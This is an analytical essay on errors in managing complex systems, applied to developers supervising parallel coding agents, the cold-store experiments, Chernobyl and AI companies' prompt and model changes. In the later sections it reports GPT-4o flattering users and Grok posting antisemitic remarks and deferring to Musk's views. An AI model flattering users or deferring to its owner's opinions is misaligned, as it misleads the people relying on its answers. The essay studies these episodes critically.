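Many software developers now face a similar task. A coding agent is an AI system that does a programming job on its own by reading the existing program, editing files, running commands and testing the result. This can take a while, so a developer may start a second agent on another job instead of waiting. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experienced users of such agents, most of whom usually ran two to four at once. On average, they did 45 percent of their coding this way.

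A developer might be overseeing three agents, one repairing a fault in the payment page, one writing tests, and one converting the customer database to a new format. If she answers every agent's questions promptly but never reads through any finished work, she is vagabonding. She is encapsulated if she spends the afternoon polishing the tests while the third agent garbles customer records. An observer could look for jobs she had neither accepted nor cancelled, ask her why she turned to the tests, and find out when she last looked at the database.

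Several of the developers Long and colleagues interviewed had discovered that an agent was waiting for an answer nobody had given. Errors and requests for clarification were among the signals that most often led developers to step in, but they were also the ones developers most reliably missed. One interviewee said they had forgotten the instructions they gave in the first window by the time they got back to it. Another occasionally missed alerts when absorbed in a single session, the closest any interviewee came to describing encapsulation.

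Many of them also sensibly chose one main job to watch closely and left the others to check later, which gave them a reason to stay where they were and a plan for returning to the others. Eleven of the 14 divided the work so that the agents would not touch each other's output. This made it safer to leave an agent alone, since a mistake in one job was less likely to spoil another.

Long and colleagues then built a tool, also called ParallelPilot, with a planning screen, a log of each agent's work and a dashboard. Sixteen developers, nearly all fairly new to running agents in parallel, tried it in an experiment. Each had 20 minutes for six small jobs with the tool and 20 minutes for six comparable jobs without it. Half used the tool first.

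| Average of 16 developers (ratings from 1 to 7) | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Rating: I was switching, not progressing | 3.81 | 2.25 |
| Rating: I noticed when agents finished or needed me | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Rating: my interventions redirected the agent | 3.94 | 4.13 |
| Rating: I felt in control | 3.94 | 4.31 |

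The first four differences are statistically significant and the last two are not. The rating for switching without progressing is the closest measure of vagabonding, but it reflects how people felt after 20 minutes, and some may have felt scattered while doing good work. Developers left an average of 1.8 jobs undone without the tool and 0.3 with it, but this is also weak evidence about vagabonding because a job can be undone when time runs out. Before using the tool, developers also watched a short video on supervising several agents, and its advice may explain some of the improvement.

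The experiment shows that a dashboard can help people keep more agents busy, but not that they check the agents' work any better, because nobody was required to review code. One developer preferred to work without the tool, partly out of fear of giving up control, and admitted to "not thinking as hard" when using it.

The dashboard may also encourage the repair service habit, although the experiment did not test this. It highlights agents that have a question, report an error, stop making progress or finish. An agent that is doing the wrong thing may need help more urgently than any of these, but it would show up as "running". A developer could notice the problem by reading the dashboard's one-line summary of what each agent is doing, but probably would not if they only responded to the blinking cards.

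### How closely developers look

Vagabonding should make people review work less thoroughly, because someone who keeps moving on has little time to read. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers about their reviewing in August and September 2026. Agents often ask for permission before they run a command or open a file, and 64 percent of the developers often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Following changes across files, sessions or agents was also very or extremely demanding for 58 percent.

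Reading code and approving actions seem to be mostly separate habits among the developers surveyed. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that their agents wrote, 61 percent still often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of everyone else. This gives little sign of encapsulation, in which programmers would retreat into code because it is familiar and leave commands that might delete data unread. If careful reading used up the attention that approvals needed, the careful readers should have been laxer about approvals than everyone else. They were slightly stricter, though the difference may be due to chance.

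Approving actions without a close look may also be a reasonable way to spread attention. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which experienced users allowed automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. These users may have been watching for signs of trouble instead of reading every request, much as a good mayor asks fewer and better questions. They may also have interrupted more because they ran into more problems.

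In the survey, the most common reasons developers gave for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65 percent), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54 percent), or had changed more than they had asked for (51 percent). These are good reasons to turn to an agent. But the developers picked them from a list some time later, and may have forgotten the times they switched windows because something on the screen caught their eye. Some switches are also forced. In the same survey, 39 percent often reached a usage limit before a task was done, and leaving a task because the agent has stopped working is not vagabonding.

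The answers are self-reports from volunteers, and Wu and colleagues did not set out to study parallel work. Although 91 percent of the developers used at least two different agents, they may have used them on different days. Developers who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other tasks also tended to say that other people's productivity with agents made them doubt their own way of working (a moderate correlation of 0.37). Dörner attributes both thematic vagabonding and encapsulation to a low estimate of one's own chances of success, so his theory would predict a link like this, but the survey can't show whether the doubt or the difficulty came first.

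Even a single agent can divide a person's attention. According to *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), people who turn to other work while an agent is busy end up monitoring both, because the agent may finish, get stuck or ask for something at any moment. Four participants in that study also ran several agents at once in their own work, and one kept track of them by "skipping between conversations". The study tested a tool called Sidecar, which seemed to reduce the time people spent away from the agent's tab. This is probably an advantage with one agent, but with five, a tool that holds people's attention on one of them could encourage encapsulation unless it chooses the right one. The paper suggests that later versions might prioritize the agents that need the most attention.

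None of these studies measures vagabonding or encapsulation directly, and screen recordings alone would not be enough to do so. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a study of ten developers working with a coding agent, warns that an open window, a moving cursor or scrolling does not prove that anyone is paying attention, and that the share of time spent on an activity does not show how well people checked the work. Counting window changes would therefore not show whether a developer was supervising well.

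A better study would follow each agent's job after the developer turned away, recording how long the job waited, what went wrong in the meantime and whether the developer came back. Logs like those in ParallelPilot already contain much of this. Developers' reasons for switching are harder to collect, because asking about every switch would interrupt them again. Researchers could replay a recording to them afterwards, though some of their explanations will be neater than their actual reasons. In ordinary work, even the logs may be missing, since only 20 percent of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they logged or audited what their agents did.

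## Overcorrection: reacting to the latest reading

Someone who works steadily on the right problem can still make it worse by correcting too often. This is called overcorrection, or sometimes ad hoc overcorrection, because the person responds only to the current situation and ignores the effects of earlier corrections that have yet to appear. For example, a hotel guest who finds the shower cold turns the tap towards hot, feels no change because the hot water is still in the pipe, and turns it further. The water then arrives scalding, and the guest turns the tap back too far.

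Dörner's English translator calls overcorrection "oversteering." The blog Mistake Bank (2013) quotes his book's explanation: "We regulate the situation and not the process." The situation is the reading at one moment, such as cold water, while the process is how the readings are changing and what will change them next.

To tell whether someone overcorrected, one needs to know what they had already set in motion and whether they took it into account. A strong measure or a later reversal isn't proof by itself. A fire commander may be right to send every unit to a fire beside a town, a doctor may plan to start a treatment with a large dose and then reduce it, and a driver who steers into a bend has to steer out of it again.

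### Three corrections for one gap

A small example shows how much damage a delay can do. Suppose a room is 8 degrees too warm and somebody has to bring the gap to 0. Each correction takes a while to work:

gap(t+1) = gap(t) + correction(t−2)

The gap at the next step is the present gap plus the correction ordered two steps ago, so an order given at step 0 first affects the gap at step 3. At every step, one person orders a correction equal to the whole visible gap, while another first subtracts the corrections already under way.

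| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap, correcting what is visible | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | −8 | −16 | −16 | −8 | 8 | 24 |
| Correction ordered | −8 | −8 | −8 | 0 | 8 | 16 | 16 | 8 | −8 | −24 |
| Gap, subtracting what is under way | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correction ordered | −8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both people start by ordering 8 degrees of cooling, which is exactly what the room needs. At steps 1 and 2 the thermometer still reads 8 degrees too high, so the person who trusts it orders another 8 degrees each time. That makes 24 degrees of cooling on order when the room needs only 8. At step 3 the room reaches the right temperature and this person orders nothing, but 16 degrees of cooling are still to come. After that, each swing is larger than the one before.

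Subtracting works only for someone who knows roughly how long a correction takes and how strong it is. Anyone else can make smaller corrections instead. Correcting half the visible gap at each step still makes the room 6 degrees too cold and then 4.5 too warm, but the swings slowly die away. Correcting a quarter of it brings the room to within about 1 degree by step 6 and keeps it there. In this example, the swings grow once the share exceeds about 62 percent. Smaller corrections take longer, though, since someone who subtracts is finished at step 3, and the delay could matter if the room is full of food.

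### The cold store

Reichert-Lieberknecht and Dörner (1987) gave people a task of this kind in *Heurismen beim Umgang mit einem "einfachen" dynamischen System* ("Heuristics in dealing with a 'simple' dynamic system"). The study appeared in a journal in 1988, and Funke's *Wissen über dynamische Systeme* (1992) describes its design. The experimenters told 54 students that the automatic temperature control of a cold store had failed, and that they would have to control the temperature by hand to save the food. Each student had a lever, a target temperature and up to 100 chances to adjust the lever.

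Only about 20 percent of the 54 students, or roughly 11, succeeded. According to Funke, the main difficulty was the delay between moving the lever and seeing the result. A few students recognised the delay and planned ahead, while others based each adjustment on the latest reading. Some students who controlled the temperature well could not say what rule they were following.

Compared with Lohhausen and its 2,000 variables, the store was tiny. Funke prints its two equations:

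r(t) = r(t−1) + 0.1 × (s(t) − r(t−1)) − q(t−1)

q(t) = 0.3 × (r(t−v) − u(t))

Here r is the temperature in the store, s the temperature outside, u the lever setting and q the cooling. At each step the store's temperature moves a tenth of the way towards the temperature outside. The cooling depends on how far above the lever setting the store was v steps earlier, so it may still be reacting to a temperature the store no longer has.

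In an invented example, it is 20 degrees outside and the store should be at 4. The store settles at a quarter of the outside temperature plus three quarters of the lever setting, so setting the lever to 4 would bring it to 8 degrees. The right setting is about −1.3. Suppose the store has been steady at 12 degrees, the delay v is three steps, and a student moves the lever straight to −1.3 and leaves it there. After three steps the store is at 3.3 degrees, which looks like success. After six it is at −0.3, and after thirteen it is back up to 6.2. The swings get smaller and the store eventually settles at 4.

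So even at the correct setting, the store is much too cold at first and then too warm. A student who sees −0.3 and raises the lever abandons the correct setting and adds heat to a store that was about to warm up anyway. As long as the weather outside doesn't change, the best policy is to find one setting and wait. The experiment may have made waiting harder than necessary, because somebody with 100 opportunities to act may feel they ought to use them.

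Reichert-Lieberknecht and Dörner also wrote a program that operated the lever in place of a student. With suitable settings, it strayed about as far from the target as the students did and intervened about as often. Funke thought this resemblance was too weak a test for an experimental science, and pointed out that the program covered only the cold store. His objection seems right about the program as an explanation of the students' thinking, since quite different ways of thinking could produce the same lever movements, but it doesn't affect the students' own results.

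Andresen and Schmid point out in *Transfer beim Umgang mit einem einfachen dynamischen System* that people who control blood pressure with drugs or the economy with interest rates face similar delays. These people usually work with a graph of past readings. A graph might help by saving them from having to remember the readings, or by letting them see a pattern and develop a strategy. To separate these two explanations, Andresen and Schmid had 80 people control a palm house and then the cold store, which worked in the same way but had a different story and target. Half had a graph in the palm house and half had one in the cold store. If graphs help people find a strategy, those who had one in the palm house should also do better in the cold store, even without it. The published summary explains the predictions but gives no results.

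*Illuminating the Logic of Stock Management Failure*, by Strohhecker, lists other studies in which people controlled delayed systems similarly poorly. In John Sterman's study of the beer game, teams ran a supply chain in which orders took weeks to arrive, and their average costs were ten times the benchmark. Sterman traced much of this to players who paid too little attention to beer they had ordered but not yet received, the same mistake as in the table above. In another study, 74 percent of people managing a previously unfished stock bought too many boats.

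Strohhecker tested 79 business students to see whether people overcorrect because they do not understand how things accumulate, for example that a bathtub keeps filling as long as more water runs in than out. The students managed the stock of a factory where production took three weeks, then answered questions about accumulation, scoring 49 percent on average. Those who understood accumulation better also managed the stock somewhat better, but the link almost disappeared once Strohhecker took intelligence and economic knowledge into account. Teaching people about accumulation may therefore do little to stop them overcorrecting.

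The cold store and the beer game are better evidence for overcorrection than Tanaland or Lohhausen, because delay is the main difficulty in both and the experimenters know what a good player would do. But poor results alone don't show overcorrection. A student who barely touches the lever can also spoil the food, and presumably a few of the 80 percent who failed in the cold store did so this way.

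### Chernobyl

Dörner used the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 to argue that experts oversteer too. According to Salge, in *Lessons from the Chernobyl Nuclear Power Plant Accident*, the operators knew the experiment they were running, and Dörner writes that they had recently received a prize for long periods of uninterrupted operation. He thought the disaster's immediate causes were entirely psychological.

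Funke summarises Dörner's account of how the Chernobyl reactor's power fell far below the 25 percent planned for the test. The operators began lowering it at 1 p.m. on April 25, but an hour later the controllers in Kiev asked them to keep supplying electricity, and they could not resume the reduction until after 11 p.m. By 12:30 a.m. the reactor was at 1 percent. An operator had been lowering the power by hand, and Dörner thought the operator overshot because he ignored the reactor's tendency to slow itself down.

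Half an hour later the crew had brought the power back to 7 percent and decided to go ahead with the test. They switched on all eight cooling pumps as a precaution, which lowered the steam pressure the test needed. They tripled the flow of water to restore it, but the pressure fell further. Meanwhile the control rods, which hold back the chain reaction, were moving out of the reactor. Only six to eight were left inside when the shift leader asked about them. Two minutes later the crew tried an emergency stop, and the reactor exploded.

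Dörner saw in this a tendency to overdo measures under time pressure, a failure to consider side effects and an underestimate of how fast an exponential process accelerates. The fall to 1 percent is his clearest example of overcorrection because a person was steering by hand toward a target and the effect arrived late. When a reactor's power drops, xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons, keeps building up inside it for hours and slows the reaction further. Someone who lowers the power has to allow for the xenon, much as the person in the table has to allow for the cooling already ordered.

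This reading rests on the official account that Soviet experts presented to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in August 1986. The agency's safety advisers found the account plausible at first, but they revised it in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually known as INSAG-7, which put much more weight on the reactor's design.

The revised report, INSAG-7, weakens Dörner's best example. The first report had called the fall in power an operator error, but INSAG-7 cites newer accounts in which there was no operator error as such. A Soviet commission wrote that the cause was unknown and that the power could not be controlled, and Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's former deputy chief engineer for operations, said that the control system had not worked properly. If these accounts are right, the operators did not oversteer when the power fell.

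INSAG-7 also describes instruments that would have made the reactor very difficult to control well. At low power, with some systems switched off, the crew had no detectors inside the core and relied mainly on experience and intuition. An operator might have to make up to 1,000 adjustments an hour. The crew also needed to know the reactivity margin, a measure of how much control the rods still provided. The computer that calculated it stood about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to go through its measurements, whereas the readings in the cold store were up to date. During the test the computer became unreliable, and the operator probably didn't know the margin.

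The emergency stop may also have helped cause the explosion. The control rods had graphite ends, and when they entered from their highest position they pushed water out of the lower part of the core and briefly increased the reaction there. The IAEA's advisers thought this probably contributed decisively to the explosion. Engineers had discovered the effect at another plant in 1983, but nobody corrected it. An operator who pressed the button therefore had good reason to expect it to stop the reactor, but its first effect was the opposite.

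INSAG-7 still faults the crew. It calls some of their critical actions "most ill judged" and criticizes them most strongly for changing the test on the spot. The procedure called for 700 megawatts of heat, but when they could not get the power back above 200, they went ahead at 200 without stopping to think. They had also pulled out nearly all the control rods, far beyond the permitted limit. This looks more like an unchecked side effect than overcorrection, since pulling the rods gave them the power they wanted but used up their means of stopping the reactor.

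Dörner and Güss still named human error as the principal cause in 2022, but the two analyses they cite for it date from 1986 and 1990, before the revision. Salge's middle position is more convincing. In the Chernobyl reactor, losing cooling water sped up the reaction, whereas in Western reactors it slows it down, so its design left the operators less and less time to correct a mistake. The disaster still illustrates well how hard it is to steer a system with delays and poor instruments, but it is no longer good evidence that experienced people oversteer.

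### Grok's instructions

An AI company can change a chatbot's behaviour almost immediately by rewriting its system prompt, so the arithmetic of the cold store does not apply directly. But it can take days for the company to learn how the chatbot behaves across millions of different conversations, and if it rewrites the prompt again before then, it is acting on an incomplete reading.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, changed the instructions of its chatbot Grok several times in the summer of 2025. On May 14, Grok began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI said the next day that somebody had made an unauthorised change to the prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It promised to publish its prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review and to set up a team to monitor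 Grok's answers around the clock.

In June, Musk complained that Grok was parroting the traditional media and said he was working on it. In early July, xAI added a line to Grok's published prompt telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On July 8, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks, and xAI removed the line.

This looks like overcorrection. Musk found Grok too conventional, the company pushed it the other way, it went much too far, and the company pulled back within days. Musk wrote that month that avoiding both extremes was surprisingly hard, and that he had spent several hours trying to do so with the prompt.

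xAI's explanation of July 12 is different. It blamed an update to code outside the language model, active for 16 hours, which had brought old instructions back into use. To find the cause, its staff removed parts of the instructions and tested what happened. They named several lines as responsible, including one that told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and others that told it to match the tone of the post it was answering. On this account Grok went wrong because of an accident with discarded instructions, and nobody had chosen too strong a dose. Testing the lines one by one is also quite unlike reacting to the latest reading, although xAI had already deleted the published line before it announced the results.

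A few days later xAI changed the prompt of its new model, Grok 4, because the model, when asked for its opinion, had been searching for what Musk or the company had said on the subject. This change fixed a new fault and did not reverse an earlier correction, so it looks like ordinary repair.

If the May change was unauthorised, that episode doesn't fit the pattern either, because xAI responded with new procedures, not an opposite instruction. The remaining candidate is the line about political incorrectness, which xAI removed two days after adding it. If xAI added the line in response to Musk's complaint and expected a mild effect, removing it ended an overcorrection. If the line did little and the old code did the damage, removing it was a sensible precaution during an emergency. The public statements don't settle which explanation is right. A dated note of why the line was added, what it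 was meant to change and how long staff planned to wait before judging it would probably be enough to settle it.

### GPT-5's tone

OpenAI's case seems at first to fit better. In April 2025 it withdrew an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. On August 7 it released GPT-5, which it described as less effusively agreeable than GPT-4o and as using fewer unnecessary emojis, and it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day. Many users found GPT-5 cold, and some wanted GPT-4o back. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. On August 12 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that a warmer personality was coming, though one that most users would find less annoying than GPT-4o's. On August 15 the company announced that it was making GPT-5 warmer and friendlier because people had found it too formal.

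GPT-5 apparently became too cold as a side effect of OpenAI's effort to reduce flattery, not because the company reduced flattery too far. OpenAI reported that in tests designed to provoke sycophancy, the share of sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5 percent to less than 6 percent, so if the target is zero, GPT-5 had not overshot it. The change from too flattering to too cold to warmer again looks like the start of a swing only if flattery and warmth are treated as one quantity.

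The August change also looks modest in OpenAI's own description. OpenAI called the changes subtle and gave phrases such as "Good question" as examples. It also said that sycophancy, the problem in April, had not risen in its internal tests compared with the earlier GPT-5. In November it presented GPT-5.1 as warmer still. An overcorrection would have to be reversed, so a second step in the same direction suggests that the first was, if anything, too small.

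The timing is more doubtful. OpenAI announced the new tone eight days after the release, when many of those complaining had just lost a chatbot they were used to. Some would probably have got used to GPT-5 in a month, as people do with a redesigned website, and others would have left. That adjustment had yet to happen, and nobody could infer it from the first week's complaints. OpenAI may have allowed for it and decided that a small change was worth making anyway, or it may have just reacted to the loudest complaints; its statements are consistent with either explanation.

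## Failing to form and test hypotheses

People can wait for a correction to take effect and still learn little from it if they didn't predict what it would do. A testable hypothesis can be as simple as "The flies are killing the cattle, so if we spray, fewer will die next year." It is testable because next year's figures could show that it was wrong.

People can go wrong with hypotheses in four ways. Suppose sales fall at a chocolate manufacturer. One manager cuts production without asking why sales fell, so he has no hypothesis. A second blames the price, as she does for every problem at the firm. A third reasonably suspects the price but never checks. A fourth asks the customers, learns that they don't mind the price, and lowers it anyway. The last three all lower the price, so an observer couldn't tell from that decision alone which mistake each had made.

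### What the mayors asked

The good mayors of Lohhausen came to ask fewer but more detailed questions, as one would expect of people with hypotheses. A hypothesis gives a mayor a reason to prefer some questions to others. For example, a mayor who suspects that young people are leaving because they can't find apprenticeships needs a few particular figures.

Their habit of restating answers may have helped them connect facts. In Dörner's example, the mayor redescribed 353 apprentices without a place as 353 school leavers, which was a reminder that these young people came from the schools and that more would follow next year. Dörner said only that the habit was interesting for a theory of how people process information, so this reading is speculative.

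*The Logic of Failure Response* (2020), a post on a university course blog, adds that, according to Dörner's book, the good participants asked more "why" questions, as opposed to "what" questions. The answer to "Why do the workshops take so few?" is a possible cause that the mayor can test, whereas the answer to "How many have no place?" is a number. According to a programmer's blog summary of the book, people who did badly often proposed hypotheses without testing them, or looked only at cases where they expected to be right. Both accounts are second-hand and give no figures.

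It is also unclear whether good questions made the towns prosper. The difference in questioning appeared only as the towns' fortunes diverged, so good mayors may have asked fewer questions partly because less was going wrong. But that would not explain why their questions were more detailed, because there are plenty of details to ask about in a failing town.

*notes on the logic of failure* (2016), a reader's summary of the book, recommends treating the town studies as exploratory, partly because the experimenters seem to have had a lot of room to influence which behaviour succeeded. This is sensible, because the recordings can suggest ideas about what successful people do but can't test those ideas well.

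### Where a first guess comes from

Dörner argued in his lecture that people must know something about a system before they can ask sensible questions about it. When the system is unfamiliar, that first rough knowledge comes from general models and analogies. Somebody might picture money in an economy as water flowing between tanks, or use the steps of rolling a cigarette to work out the basic steps of making a refrigerator. A mayor who applied the cigarette analogy to the watch factory would soon have questions about where the materials came from and how long workers took to learn the job.

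Dörner said such analogies are usually not quite right but help people start on a problem. The participants who did poorly kept complaining that nothing occurred to them, and he thought this was because they could not think in metaphors.

Conclusions drawn by analogy still need checking. One CHOCO FINE team saw that a competitor, Vienna Style, was selling a lot of milk chocolate, and changed its own to match. The new chocolate sold worse than the old one. Dörner and Güss explain that Vienna Style appealed to young professionals, with whom the team's firm had no special connection. The firm's own customers disliked the new chocolate, and Vienna Style's customers did not want it either. The team had assumed that the chocolate itself explained the competitor's success, and could have tested this by finding out who was buying Vienna Style's chocolate.

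People can sometimes manage without a hypothesis they can put into words, as some students did in the cold store. But those students could develop a feel for the system by adjusting a single control again and again. A mayor of Lohhausen had far fewer chances to make adjustments and far more variables to handle, and a drastic measure taken just to see what happened might have damaged the town beyond repair. Explicit hypotheses were therefore more useful in Lohhausen, but also harder and riskier to test.

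### Why the chocolate isn't selling

One CHOCO FINE team decided that its problem was a lack of orders, took measures to increase sales and succeeded. When one product later sold badly, the team assumed the same cause and repeated the measures. This time the measures failed because the firm had too few sales representatives. The team had not looked for another cause because, as one member said, "we knew how the sales work[ed]".

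Another team found that demand for its nut chocolate was high and the factory had made enough, yet sales were low. It concluded that the dealers must have had better offers from a competitor. The production table showed a simpler cause. The factory had made no nut chocolate until the second half of the month. In a third case, a participant saw that nothing had sold and proposed cutting production without suggesting a cause.

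A few figures would help tell these causes apart. If demand is weak, market research should find few people who want the product. If the firm lacks representatives, people want it but the firm can't sell it to them. If production started late, sales should recover on their own the next month. The team with the nut chocolate could have tested its explanation by waiting a month, though a real competitor might have used that month to win over more dealers.

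The first team was right to begin with the explanation that had worked before, but it made the mistake of looking only for information that resembled the earlier case. Schaub describes how people can come to treat a method that succeeds under certain conditions as a cure-all. Dörner called this *Methodismus*, a term borrowed from the military theorist Clausewitz. Schaub recommends asking why a method works while it is still working, so that one can recognise when the conditions change.

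Two other teams did not ask why their bitter chocolate was selling well. One said it already knew that sales were high and moved on, although the reason might have helped it improve its other products. The other concluded from the high sales that customers would pay more, and raised the price. Sales fell and the firm earned less, because the low price had been one of the main reasons customers were buying the chocolate.

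When a team attributes every drop in sales to weak demand, it comes close to what Schaub calls *Zentralreduktion*, tracing everything in a system back to one central cause. In a book Schaub quotes, Dörner explains that this is attractive because it saves people the work of analysing the connections, and later saves time when they gather information and plan. He also saw some merit in such a hypothesis because it covers the whole system.

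One cause sometimes explains most of what is happening, as when a single slow machine limits a factory's output. A single-cause hypothesis becomes a mistake when the person can't name any result that would count against it. Schaub mentions people who blamed their failed plans on hostile forces such as the CIA, the KGB or the experimenter. No outcome can test that idea, because an enemy who can ruin any plan is compatible with every outcome.

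### Flies that did not multiply

One MORO team sprayed insecticide against the tsetse flies. When the fly count rose from about 30,000 the previous year to 30,500, the team decided that spraying was useless and stopped. The flies then multiplied, with catastrophic consequences for the herd.

The team compared this year's fly count with last year's, but should have compared it with what this year's count would have been without spraying. If the flies increase by 30 percent a year when nobody sprays, for example, there would have been 39,000 of them this year, so a count of 30,500 would mean that the insecticide had reduced the number by 8,500.

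A steady count by itself fits two hypotheses, that the insecticide does nothing and the number of flies is stable anyway, or that the insecticide cancels out their growth. The introduction to MORO mentions that the flies have multiplied, which supports the second. If a growing population stops growing when somebody sprays it, the spray is a plausible reason, though not the only possible one.

Stopping was a good way to test whether the insecticide worked. If it did nothing, the count a year later should still have been around 30,000, and if it worked, the count should have been much higher. A team that treated the stop as an experiment would have planned to count the flies the next year and resume spraying if there were more. Dörner and Güss mention no such plan. The team did check what spraying had done, so its action was not ballistic at the start, but it misread the result and then acted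 as if the matter were settled.

### Why 1,000 cattle were not enough

Another MORO team calculated how many cattle the tribe needed. The Moros slaughtered 150 a year, and the team assumed the herd grew by 25 percent a year, so 1,000 cattle seemed enough to produce 250 new ones, 100 more than the tribe would slaughter. The team sold every animal above 1,000 and at first made a lot of money. Then the herd shrank steeply, and the team had to spend heavily to bring it back to the necessary number, about 2,800.

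This team had a clear hypothesis with numbers in it, which is better than having none. But it depended on three assumptions that Dörner and Güss show to be wrong:

- *Every herd grows by 25 percent.* Growth depends on the animals' ages, and a herd made up of young cattle does not grow at all. The team needed growth of at least 15 percent to replace the 150 animals slaughtered.
- *Slaughter is the only loss.* Sleeping sickness, which tsetse flies spread, also kills cattle. If 250 calves are born, 100 deaths from disease use up the whole surplus.
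- *The Moros will always need 150 cattle a year.* As the tribe grows, it slaughters more. If its needs grew by 5 percent a year, they would pass 250 cattle in the eleventh year of a twenty-year game.

A small error in any one assumption might do little harm, but small errors in several can combine to turn growth into collapse. In the invented example below, the herd is younger than average and produces calves at 20 percent a year, disease kills 10 percent, and the number slaughtered rises by 3 percent a year from 150.

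| Cattle at the end of year | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the team's assumptions | 1,000 | 1,225 | 1,577 | 2,126 | 2,984 |
| With the changed assumptions | 1,000 | 891 | 739 | 534 | 265 |

In the second row, the herd dies out in the tenth year. Under the same conditions, a herd of 2,800 would grow, because its 10 percent net growth adds 280 animals in the first year, well above the 150 slaughtered. A herd of 1,000 gains only 100. The slaughter is therefore sustainable only if the herd is large enough. But a larger herd also needs more grass, so the team could not simply keep as many cattle as possible.

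The team could easily have tested its hypothesis. On request, the experimenter would read out background texts on matters such as cattle breeding. The team could also have sold a few hundred animals first and waited a year. By its own figures, a herd of 1,000 would grow to 1,100, but under the changed assumptions in the table it would shrink to 950. The team would have noticed the difference before selling everything it could spare.

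### Keeping a hypothesis against the evidence

A CHOCO FINE team decided to advertise its products as modern. It did market research only afterwards, and found that customers did not care much whether chocolate was modern. The team did not change its advertising. Dörner and Güss suggest that the members may have been tired of discussing advertising and wanted to keep the peace. A lack of curiosity doesn't explain the failure, because the team had done the research.

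Schaub describes subtler ways of protecting a hypothesis. People may collect only information that fits it, or pay attention only to the results they predicted. They may also explain a failed prediction by special circumstances that supposedly applied only that once. Dörner calls this *immunisierende Marginalkonditionierung*, which roughly means adding conditions at the edges to make a hypothesis immune to refutation.

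However, adding a condition can also improve a hypothesis. Another CHOCO FINE team had been unable to meet demand for a product, and one member declared that lost customers would never return. Dörner and Güss improve this claim by adding the condition that a competitor sells something similar. Otherwise, they say, customers may come back.

"Customers stay away if a competitor has a similar product" can still turn out wrong, because it predicts what will happen in the next shortage, whereas "Customers would normally have stayed away, but last month was unusual" predicts nothing unless somebody says what was unusual about it. A simple precaution is to write down, before looking at the results, which ones would be reason to give up the hypothesis. The advertising team could have agreed before the market research to change the campaign if fewer than, say, a fifth of customers mentioned modernity.

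### When there is no time to find out

Testing a hypothesis takes time, and a fire commander who studies the wind for ten minutes may lose a town. Dörner thought that quick, familiar reactions made sense when people faced sabre-toothed tigers, but no longer do when danger signals arrive by telex and on screens. But Schaub accepts that long planning may be wrong under time pressure. The medium matters less than Dörner's remark suggests, because WINFIRE's fires also appear on a screen and still need a fast response.

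Whether to investigate depends on how much harm the delay would do and how likely the answer is to change the decision. Suppose working out where a fire will go takes five minutes, during which 20 houses burn. There is a one in ten chance that the commander would then send the trucks somewhere better and save 50 houses. On average, investigating would save 5 houses and lose 20, so the commander should send the trucks at once. The MORO team that stopped spraying should have investigated, because it had almost nothing to lose by asking another question and the herd depended on the answer.

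A commander who acts at once usually still has a hypothesis, for example that water will put out the fire and that the fire will move with the wind. He hasn't tested it on this fire, but he can test it as he acts by watching whether the fire shrinks, and move the trucks if it doesn't.

A commander can also do some of the thinking in advance. Many WINFIRE participants saw no fire at the start and decided to wait. They had already learned in a practice round that the trucks were slow, so they could have predicted that trucks kept in one place would arrive late, and used the time to spread them out near the towns. Acting without a hypothesis is therefore easier to excuse when a commander had no quiet time beforehand. It becomes harder to excuse as the emergency goes on, because after sending several trucks without success he should have some idea of why they did not help.

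### Overlapping faults at Anthropic

In August and early September 2025, faults in Anthropic's systems made some answers from its Claude models worse. The company began investigating around the beginning of September and reported its progress in a public log, *Model output quality* (Anthropic, 2025). By September 9 it had found and fixed two faults, whose dates Willison (2025) quotes. One affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from August 5 to September 4, with more affected from August 29. The other affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and a smaller model, Haiku 3.5, from August 26 to September 5. Anthropic had earlier reported a fault that affected Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours.

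Some users thought Anthropic was deliberately making Claude worse to save money, which the company denied. This is a single-cause hypothesis, but it can be tested. If Anthropic were saving money this way, answers should get worse when demand was high, and for a large share of requests, since degrading a small share would save little. If software faults were the cause, the problems should start when the software changed and end when it was repaired. The published dates and percentages fit software faults better, although they come from Anthropic, which had an interest in the outcome.

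Overlapping faults can also mislead an investigator. From August 26 to September 4, both faults affected Sonnet 4. Anyone who plotted its bad answers would probably have seen a rise in the last days of August and looked for something that changed then. The fault that began on August 26 would seem to explain the rise, even if much of it came from the older fault getting worse on August 29. An investigator who found one real cause that began at about the right time might well stop looking, much as the CHOCO FINE team did when it recognised a sales problem it had solved before.

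The older fault affected only Sonnet 4, so it could not explain bad answers from Haiku 3.5. Before August 26, Sonnet 4 had the older fault but not the newer one. An investigator could therefore isolate each fault by comparing models, though this is much easier to see once the dates are known. In experiments where auditors search for an objective hidden in a model, there is a known answer to find, whereas Anthropic's engineers could not know how many faults there were.

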